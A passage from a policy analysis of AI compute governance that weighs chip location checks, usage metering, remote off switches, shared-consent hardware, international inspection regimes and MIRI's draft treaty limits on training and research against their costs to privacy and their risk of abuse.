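| 60-fold (MIRI) | Less than one | Less than one | 1.9 |

Tadepalli's range alone runs from about 4,000 chips after five years down to one or two. The entries below one chip imply that, on the faster estimates, a regime aimed at a fixed capability would have to deal with single machines well before the five years were up. These entries should not be taken literally, though, because a chip needs enough memory for the model and a trend this steep may not last.

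Enforcement itself could slow the fall in the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more in larger training runs. In the paper's experiments, one of them, the Transformer design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a tiny run and 26 times less in a run thirty times as large. If this pattern holds, someone training in secret on a few chips benefits less from new methods than a big company does, and a cap on the size of training runs would prevent much of the progress.

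Ho doubts this because the experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to runs 100,000 times as large. Models also improved in the year before Ho wrote, although training compute grew little, and Ho thinks better data explains this more easily. Developers can keep improving data under a cap on compute. Barnett therefore expects that governments would also have to restrict some AI research to hold back development for more than a few months. One way is to keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Few people can advance the frontier, so this would add little to the number of people monitored, but it would place severe demands on each of them. It would also stop working once AI systems could do the research themselves.

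The evidence does not establish which rate is right. Tadepalli's central estimate and Ho's give a range of roughly three to eight years before small clusters can reach a fixed level of capability. A government planning a fixed-capability regime should expect to have to decide how to handle private hardware within that time.

### How far MIRI's verification study expects monitoring to go

Scher and Thiergart, writing for MIRI, ask which computers the United States and China would have to monitor to verify a treaty on AI development. They say the 50 largest data centres in the world might be enough if everything goes well, but they think verification will more likely require monitoring much more compute, especially as time passes. They do not estimate how much more, and Barnett and Scher still listed this as an open research question six months later.

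Their main reason is distributed training, in which chips in different places work on the same model. A country that wanted to hide a run of 100,000 H100s could divide it among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart suppose that this might cost 30% more, which a state could easily afford. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be hard to pick out. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at about 500, and monitoring all of them would still miss sites this small.

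Searching every smaller data centre would be a poor solution, because most of them contain no AI chips. More than 80% of the power data centres used in 2024 went to non-AI computing. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips from the factory. This is more reliable, and it is less intrusive because it leaves the owners of ordinary servers alone.

Scher and Thiergart are uneasy about consumer hardware. If people could pool gaming cards for a large training run, as they have pooled computers to mine cryptocurrency, verification would be in serious trouble, and the countermeasures could seriously harm privacy. They expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice such a pool. This is plausible for a scheme that needs thousands of participants, so a government could guard against pooling without monitoring every card. The same approach would not catch one person with 15 good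 chips. Where the danger comes from running a small model that already exists, Scher and Thiergart accept that personal laptops may need monitoring.

Military sites are few, but they could host a great deal of forbidden training, and governments are least willing to open them. A duty to declare every data centre above 5 megawatts would cover buildings that run classified networks. The US Navy has at least 100 reactors, many of which could each power several hidden clusters. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to keep AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities so that inspectors never have to ask for access. Barnett adds that a state with nothing to hide may still refuse access, leaving its rivals unable to tell whether it is cheating. A regime could therefore become strict with small companies and hobbyists, who cannot refuse inspection, while leaving its largest gap at military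 bases.

Scher and Thiergart judge that the risks from dangerous AI will outweigh the drawbacks of monitoring in most cases. They do not estimate the harm to privacy, so their judgement depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is much less likely has no reason to accept that judgement for laptops.

### Whether monitoring must reach ordinary people

The main objection to compute monitoring is that it ends in the surveillance of ordinary people. Toner makes this point with a comparison to ever smaller amounts of uranium, and the worked example supports it. Monitoring taken far enough would resemble the universal surveillance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined as a last defence against cheap weapons of mass destruction. Defenders of monitoring reply that targeting only frontier AI or setting a time limit would confine it to a few hundred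 sites.

A rule aimed at the frontier can keep the number of monitored companies small for as long as the largest developers keep growing. The compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a rule covers only runs above a tenth of the largest one, its threshold rises at the same pace. This kind of rule fits well with Sastry and colleagues' exclusion of small-scale computing. But it stops covering each capability once the frontier has moved well past it. It does nothing about a terrorist who needs only a three-year-old model, or about specialised models, which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge can be dangerous with little compute.

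For a fixed capability, a time limit can reduce the number of sites to monitor, but only for a short period. At 6 megawatts for 5,000 chips, the run in the example draws about 38 megawatts at first. If compute needs fall threefold a year, the run fits into a 10-megawatt site after about 15 months, or after about seven if they fall tenfold. Until then, the enforcer could in principle monitor only the 500 or so sites above 10 megawatts, provided that nobody can split the run among smaller ones. More efficient chips would shorten the period further.

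Even a pause that both sides obey becomes harder to monitor as it goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries that stop advancing their AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. The longer the pause lasts, the less time a country that secretly started again would need to catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time the other would have to respond. To deter cheating, the two sides have to monitor more and more, until the burden of monitoring outweighs what they gain from the agreement.

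In Gan's example, cooperation can last until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement fail from the start. These figures are not a forecast, because they depend on assumed values for what each country stands to gain. But they give a reason to doubt that, unless monitoring became far cheaper or chip production slowed, a pause could last the decades that Barnett and Scher think safety research may take.

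The defenders are therefore right if large runs still need large sites and either the threshold rises with the frontier or the measure ends within a year or two. The critics are right if a government tries to keep a fixed capability from everyone for much longer than that, or once someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model, regardless of training costs. Barnett considers such a release almost impossible to reverse. Because open-weight models follow closed ones so quickly, governments could have to choose between monitoring private computers and giving up on containing misuse within months of a capability's first appearance, long before anyone could train a model with that capability on 15 chips.

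## Judging controls built into chips

Reports, customer checks and registers all depend on people telling the truth about their hardware. On-chip governance moves part of enforcement into the chip itself. If chips report reliably, an enforcer may need fewer inspections and fewer records on customers. But someone else then partly controls the owner's machine, and the possible harm depends on how much that party can make it do.

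### Location checks

A location check combines a signed reply with a time limit. Modern AI chips leave the factory with a secret key inside. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the landmark confirms that the signature belongs to that chip. The number is new each time, so an old reply can't be reused.

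The landmark also measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond and have to travel there and back, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip within 100 × *t* km. If a chip sold to a company in Kuala Lumpur answers a landmark there within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 km and cannot be in mainland China. Cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign, so the real distance is usually well below the limit, and a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away. Each landmark's limit defines a circle around it, and with several landmarks, the chip must be where the circles overlap.

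The method does not expose the data the chip is processing, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100. GPS would be more precise, but its signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an even less intrusive design, in which neighbouring systems confirm to one another that they are still together. The seller then learns whether a system has left its group, but not where the group is.

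Location checks are cheap by the standards of the industry. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The highest figure would buy only a few hundred AI chips.

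In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a more sceptical assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares ways of locating chips by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It rates timed replies and physical inspections highest, ahead of video inspections, inventory software and asking owners to post their chips in for examination. CSET recommends using timed replies to find suspicious cases and inspectors to investigate them, because inspections alone would cost more and become harder to sustain as the number of chips grows. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and expects the system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

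Location checks on chips have three weaknesses, two of which appear in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. They also cannot show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company can rent one over the internet while it sits exactly where its export licence says. Voltgrid News adds that well-resourced adversaries may be able to fake a chip's location. All three problems reduce the benefit of location checks, but the first two also limit the harm, because a system that cannot identify the building or the user is a poor tool for spying.

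The remaining danger to privacy comes mostly from whoever collects the results. CSET wants a single body to know where each chip should be, even after several resales. It recommends that a trusted third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, which makes sense because a chipmaker that ran them would have to report its own customers. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, would certify the operator, so a foreign customer who distrusts the US government has little reason to trust the operator much more.

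### From usage reports to off switches

A location check does not show whether a chip is training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. Usage metering would fill this gap. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a taxonomy of 20 mechanisms, notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and power. Each chip would sign its totals and send them to a regulator, who would add them up and compare the sum with the owner's declared training runs. In the earlier example, the regulator would see about 32,000 chips whose totals add up to 10²⁶ operations.

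Totals alone don't show whether the operations came from one large run or thousands of small ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore also considers reports on which chips are connected to one another. Ansari describes another method, in which the chip regularly records a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. Inspectors can later repeat a short stretch of the training and check whether the fingerprints match.

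Metering reveals much more than location, including how hard a company is working on its next model. In principle, a chip could prove that a training run stayed below a limit without disclosing the model or its data. But Ansari reports that the secure modes of current AI chips do not yet work for jobs spread over many chips, as all frontier training is. Cloud providers already record much of the same information for billing. In one dataset, software recognised AI training from such records with 95% accuracy, although nobody was trying to disguise it. A government that trusts its own cloud companies may therefore not need meters in the chips. Meters matter more for a treaty, because the owner of the data centre may be cheating.

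A chip could also block certain uses. It could halt after a set number of operations, refuse fast connections to chips outside an approved group, or stop working if it cannot confirm that it is in a permitted region. Such rules can reveal less information than a meter does, since the chip can apply them without reporting anything. But they take effect immediately, without an official considering whether to make an exception, and they can stop harmless work. Climate scientists use large clusters too, and Ansari found no analysis of which connection speed would prevent frontier training without restricting legitimate scientific computing. Limits on connections are also becoming less effective, because start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections.

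Expiring licences go furthest. In a design by the researcher James Petrie, which Ansari summarises, the chip works like a prepaid electricity meter:

1. The chip generates a random number for the licensing authority to sign.
2. The authority signs it, which grants the chip a certain amount of use.
3. The chip checks the signature against a key fixed in its circuits and tops up its allowance.
4. Each computation reduces the allowance, and when it reaches zero the chip stops working.

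In a milder version, a chip with an expired licence keeps 1% of its normal performance. The extra circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.

This amounts to a remote off switch, because the authority can stop the chips by withholding the next licence. The chips would also stop if the authority lost its signing key or failed to do its job. Longer licences would better protect owners from such failures, but would also let a violator keep breaking the rules for longer.

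| Design | Whom it covers | What it reveals | What the enforcer can then do | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Owners of advanced chips, mainly abroad | Roughly where each chip is | Question the owner, send inspectors, refuse further sales | Easy to switch off, though location records remain |
| Usage reports | The same owners, and indirectly the customers who rent their chips | How much training takes place, and possibly what kind | Penalise undeclared training | Fairly easy if the meter is in firmware, but old reports still contain trade secrets |
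| Blocking rules | Every owner of a chip with the rule | Possibly nothing | Prevent a whole class of uses | Depends on who can update the rule, and impossible if it is fixed in the circuits |
| Expiring licences | Every owner of a licensed chip | Little more than that the chip is in use | Switch off a chosen owner's chips | Hardest, because the chips depend on the authority for life unless it grants a permanent licence |

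### The US Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to making some form of location verification compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster backed a House version. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials can check whether they have been diverted (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The options include timed location signals, statements by companies and periodic on-site inspections. The 2025 bill would also make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

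The choice of methods makes the bill less intrusive than its critics suggest. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, points out that a data centre without an internet connection could accept inspections instead of answering signals. But the weaker options may catch few smugglers. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance.

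The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the bill does not fit how companies build, deploy and move chips. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster, who used to design chips as a physicist, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the requirements in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this."

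Foster's account is weak evidence of what Nvidia conceded, because Foster is a sponsor of the bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's own actions are better evidence that location checks are feasible. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its free tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool uses server data and signal delays to assess whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

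Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 chips, few compared with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. It relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Voltgrid News notes, and Nvidia has not given a start date or explained what happens to companies that refuse. The objection that such controls are infeasible has therefore lost most of its force for new chips, but less for older chips already in use.

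The other main objection concerns back doors, hidden ways for an outsider to get into a chip. After the bill appeared, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia replied in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). A location check requires neither a kill switch nor a back door. But if foreign customers believe otherwise, they may buy from Chinese competitors such as Huawei, and the United States would then have no way to track their chips.

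The Center for AI Safety replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions. Nvidia could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and a later law could require one. The worry is plausible. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in 2025 that Foster's original plan included preventing unlicensed chips from starting up, and O'Gara and colleagues discuss combining location checks with deactivating chips in prohibited countries. A clause that banned remote disablement would reassure foreign customers more than the current wording does.

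In July 2026, Beijing denounced the move to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the move on 3 December, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed to join the package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not passed the package as of 4 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law. One of the other two bills targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which location checks cannot detect.

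### Why discretion is more dangerous than a fixed rule

Suppose a government wants to hurt a company whose owner supports the opposition. If the company's chips obey a fixed rule, such as a ban on running in embargoed countries, the government has to change the rule. The new rule will also hit other chip owners in the same position, who will notice and have reason to object. If the chips need licences, an official can refuse to renew this company's licence. Nobody else loses anything, and the official can cite a security concern that outsiders cannot check.

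Discretionary control can also do harm without anyone using it. A company whose licences come up for renewal every month has good reason not to criticise the licensing authority. An investigation of past abuse might find no refused licences because the companies had all avoided displeasing the authority.

Governments want discretion because fixed rules miss some threats. A cap on training wouldn't stop a terrorist group that stays below it, while a licensing authority could cut the group off as soon as the authority learned of the plot. But general powers can also be used against a single firm, as when the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. An off switch in the chips would work faster than export controls and leave the firm no way to keep operating while it went to court.

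Some controls that look like fixed rules leave room for discretion. A region lock, for example, relies on landmark servers to confirm each chip's location, so whoever runs the servers could shut down one owner's chips by withholding confirmation. A rule also offers little protection if one person can rewrite it overnight and send the update only to selected chips. Controls should therefore be judged by how few people could single out a user and whether anyone else would find out.

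A plain location check is fairly safe by this test. Officials who wanted to use it against an opponent would still need inspectors to visit and prosecutors to bring a case. Some of these people may refuse, and the opponent can hire a lawyer.

### Requiring consent to change the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let rules change without giving anyone sole control over them. A second processor would sit with the AI chip in a sealed enclosure, monitor what goes in and out, and enforce the current rules. The device would disable itself if someone tried to break into it. *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses requiring every approver, or a large majority, to consent to rule changes. Updates would expire, and a baseline set of rules would serve as a fallback and a bill of rights.

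To see what consent can achieve, suppose there are three approvers, each with a 10% chance of agreeing to an abusive change and a 10% chance of blocking a necessary one.

| Who must agree | Abusive change passes | Necessary change fails |
|---|---|---|
| One approver alone | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Unanimity makes abuse a hundred times less likely than sole control does, but it also makes the rules hard to tighten when a new danger appears. The table assumes the approvers decide independently. Three close allies, or three officials whom one government can threaten, may offer little more protection than one. Rivals would be the best approvers, but they are also the most likely to block each other's proposals.

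Consent is worthless if the device has a back door. Aarne and Petrie note suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and warn that flaws in physical protections may be even harder to spot. They suggest open designs in which engineers justify every choice to the other countries. If countries don't trust each other enough for that, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different results. This might raise the overhead from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. An international body would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, testing one in a thousand would give it a 63% chance of finding at least one of them.

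These precautions make flexHEGs much better suited to an agreement between states than a licensing system run by the US government would be. They do not solve the problem for people whose own government is one of the approvers. If the United States and China both wanted to restrict dissidents' access to AI, neither would veto the other's rule. The baseline rules would be the only protection, and they would work only if even unanimous consent could not change them. Aarne and Petrie also consider supplementing the rules with discretionary enforcement, which would restore some of the power the consent requirement is meant to remove.

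### Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures

In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed instead that industrial-scale AI chips should run only if they receive weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would be the same for every chip, so nobody could keep one chip running without authorising all the others. He intended this for emergencies, when it could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two without affecting consumer hardware.

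The proposal removes the worst feature of expiring licences, the power to single out a company or a country. The signatories also have a strong reason not to withhold a signature lightly, since their own members' chips would stop too. But because a shutdown would affect everyone, it is useless against a single offender. Nobody would shut down the world's AI to stop one terrorist group, though doing so could give people time to respond if AI systems were getting out of control everywhere.

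Requiring three approvals for a rule change protects chip owners because any one body can block a new rule, but requiring all three signatures to keep the chips running puts owners at risk because any one body can shut everything down. If each body independently has a 1% chance per year of wrongly withholding its signature, through error, blackmail or a cyberattack, the chance of a needless shutdown is about 3% a year. Accepting two signatures out of three would reduce it to about 0.03%, but a body that correctly saw a disaster coming could no longer stop the chips on its own.

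The signatures also affect only the chips that check for them. A holdout that makes its own chips, or has a large stock of older ones, would keep its AI running while everyone else's stopped. It would gain from a shutdown, so it might pressure one of the signatories to cause one. The proposal therefore works best after nearly all major producers have joined, and could be dangerous before that. Governments would also press for exemptions for their armed forces, and each exemption would restore the ability to choose whose AI keeps running.

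### How soon the designs could be ready

Ansari rates the maturity of each mechanism on a four-point scale. The top rating, "currently deployable", goes mostly to measures outside the chip, such as inspections and cloud providers' records. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering work but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are technically plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are ideas without a clear path to a product.

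| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Location checks in software | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| On-chip usage metering | Requires R&D |
| Limits on connections, built into the chip | Speculative |
| Off switches and expiring licences | Requires R&D |
| Control shared by several parties | Speculative |

Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, not on tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. For shared control, Ansari found no prototype and no settled answer on who should hold the keys or what happens when a signatory does not respond. Buterin's scheme faces the same questions. Remote disablement requires R&D as a technology, but Ansari calls it speculative as a policy because few states would let others switch off their computers remotely, which even nuclear inspectors cannot do to a power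 station.

Ansari cites an estimate that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as metering and off switches, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to reach enough chips. A project that began in early 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. Small clusters may be able to reach a fixed level of capability in roughly three to eight years, so these controls could arrive too late to contain them. The controls could still help limit frontier training if it still needs huge numbers of chips and only a few companies make them. Ansari warns that chip production may not stay this concentrated, because China is investing heavily in making its own chips.

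O'Gara and colleagues conclude that, because lead times are long, research should start before anyone knows whether governments will need the mechanisms. This is reasonable for prototypes, which give nobody power over chips in use. Putting a dormant off switch into every new chip is harder to justify, because a future government could activate it without waiting for new hardware. Leaving the switch out denies governments that power, but in an emergency they would have to wait the four years that deployment takes.

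## Judging international inspection

Controls built into chips may not reach enough data centres until the 2030s, so an agreement that started sooner would rely on inspectors. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot cover a site continuously. Inspectors may also learn things unrelated to the agreement, which a country can have good reasons to hide even if it obeys every rule.

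### What inspectors would do

The least intrusive way to inspect a data centre is to monitor it remotely, which needs nobody's permission. Satellites can photograph a large site, and its heat and electricity use indicate how much computing it does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, estimate that intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. But satellite photographs don't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

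Declarations supply some of what is missing, because the owner lists the chips and what they are doing. Cameras can then confirm that no chips leave the building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspection as relatively established and invasive only during setup. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already runs more than 1,400 cameras.

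Inspectors can measure network traffic to help distinguish training from ordinary use, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run one. They could also insist on cables too slow for training. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would need access to the building, but not to any code.

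During a site visit, inspectors count chips and look for undeclared equipment. The operator keeps a record of each computation, and inspectors can also repeat a random sample of them. A mismatch exposes a false declaration. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The inspectors then add up the verified work and see whether enough chip time is left over for a forbidden training run.

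Interviews can reveal projects that no machine has recorded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews as simple and well precedented, but their value depends on how well the people interviewed can lie. Better lie detectors would help, though governments could abuse them.

| Method | Trade secrets it can reveal | Military secrets | Private data |
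|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and energy data | Size and growth of a company's computing | Location and power supply of a site | Almost none |
| Declarations | Number of chips, broad plans | Existence of military clusters | Little |
| Cameras | Layout and equipment | Guards' routines | Faces and working hours of staff |
| Network measurements | Timing and size of training runs | Bursts of activity before an operation | Little, if inspectors record only volumes |
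| Site visits | Hardware design, anything left on a screen | Weak points for an attack | Names of staff |
| Re-running samples | Code, training data, model weights | What a military model is for | Personal details in training data, users' conversations |
| Interviews | Unpublished ideas | Whatever the person knows | Contacts, career, opinions |

Re-running gives some of the best evidence but exposes the most valuable secrets. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and five include cameras, but only three include re-running.

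Baker and colleagues expect that methods based on people, such as interviews and whistleblowing, could provide some assurance with little preparation. They think states could probably evade the technical methods until much more research is done. An early agreement would therefore rely on questioning people, which is one of the most intrusive methods.

### Why proof of compliance can help an enemy

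In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states spend heavily on weapons, even when both sides would gain from agreed limits, because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal how to attack or outbuild the inspected state. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain the spending, since enough inspectors could detect it. Sometimes no level of inspection can reveal enough to satisfy one side without endangering the other.

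Suppose a state would gain 10 points by cheating successfully and lose 30 if inspectors caught it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches 25%. Suppose also that the treaty is worth 6 points to a state that complies, before subtracting the harm from leaked secrets.

| Inspection | Chance of detecting cheating | Harm from leaks at a civilian site | Harm from leaks at a military base |
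|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at the gate | 10% | 1 | 3 |
| Walking through the building | 40% | 4 | 12 |
| Reading all the code | 90% | 12 | 36 |

At the civilian site, an inspection walk through the building deters cheating and still leaves the state 2 points better off. At the military base, the state would only accept a count at the gate, which is too weak to deter cheating. So the two sides can't agree on how to inspect the base, even if the state never meant to cheat.

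Iraq before the 2003 war is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had ended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and the offices of the service that protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

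States have reached arms control agreements when they could check compliance from outside or keep inspections narrow. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships, which spies could easily see under construction. Talks on aircraft failed because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defences were. In the 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for medium-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The 1987 treaty succeeded with much narrower access, including a sensor at a Soviet factory that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

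Like a battleship, a frontier data centre is huge and takes a long time to build, so satellites may be enough to check a limit on the number of large sites. A limit on their use requires access, because the same chips can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next, much as an aircraft factory can change what it builds. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that weapons inspectors can rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accept, even when two missiles look identical. No comparable test shows whether an AI model is dangerous.

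### The draft agreement's limits on training and chips

MIRI's draft agreement illustrates how much inspection a long halt might need. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and their two representatives would initially make up its Executive Council. A technical body under the council would keep the registers and coordinate monitoring.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
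| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, access to all code and data, approved methods only, written consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is about a third of the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so it would stop the training of new frontier models. The lower limit affects far more people. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach it in 7.3 days, or about 2,800 chip-hours, which costs roughly $6,000 to $8,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. A Brazilian university would need permission from both superpowers to run a computation of this size, and either inspector could refuse. The inspectors would therefore have discretion over ordinary academic work, although the technical body could exempt fields such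 as medicine and self-driving cars.

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, register it and bring it into a declared facility. The register would list locations and serial numbers and be updated at least every 90 days. Any transfer of AI chips would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely.

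Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. But MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. The limit is therefore too low to enforce by outside observation alone, and governments would need sales records, informers and searches to find the smaller clusters.

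Verification inside the declared facilities would be continuous, using inspectors, cameras, sensors and re-runs of computations. If the technical body couldn't establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. This reverses the usual burden of proof, which makes sense if one missed training run could be catastrophic but is much harder to justify for someone who thinks such a catastrophe is very unlikely.

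The draft also allows short-notice challenge inspections of suspected sites, up to 20 a year in each country. The host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Other countries would have no such veto unless they joined the council. Scher and colleagues rely on each superpower's own intelligence services to make up for this, so the two countries most able to build dangerous AI would check each other largely by spying.

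### Restrictions on research

Limits on chips alone would not last, because the compute needed for training would keep falling until home computers were enough. Scher and colleagues doubt governments could monitor home computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. They would instead stop the research that reduces the compute needed.

The draft restricts four kinds of work:

- Better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they greatly increase its abilities or reduce the compute it needs.
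- Methods for training a model across scattered sites or evading the limits.
- Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular uses of AI, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would stay legal. An international office would sort the restricted work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research, which nobody could fund, supervise, teach or publish. The head of the technical body could move the boundary immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

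Suppose a graduate student discovers how to train language models with half the electricity. In most fields this would make a good thesis, but under the draft, publishing it could be a crime, and the student would be expected to report the discovery through a secure channel. Students can't always predict what an experiment will show, so cautious ones would avoid the whole area. Some of the research they avoided might be useful for safety, because learning how training shapes a model's behaviour can help people control the model as well as improve it. The halt is meant to give safety researchers more time, but it could make some of their work harder.

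*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check that such research had stopped. Monitoring chips would help only with large experiments. About half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. A cluster of 8 is half the size of the largest one the draft leaves unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

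Inspectors would therefore have to track people and documents. Scher lists 28 possible measures, some aimed at companies and others at individuals. Organisations with the relevant skills might have to register research plans in advance, submit papers for review before publication, and accept full-time auditors and monitoring software on employees' computers. To find secret projects, governments could interview researchers, search homes and files under international warrants, use lie detectors or run sting operations. Scher says some of the measures may prove undesirable, and that scientists have not established that polygraphs, the usual lie detectors, are reliable for screening.

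How many people would be monitored depends on who counts as a relevant researcher. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, that the main conferences draw 70,000 attendees, and that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. People with security clearances accept similar monitoring, but they chose jobs that require it and can leave. The draft provides for interviewing people who have worked on restricted topics and tracking their employment, so leaving the field would not end the monitoring.

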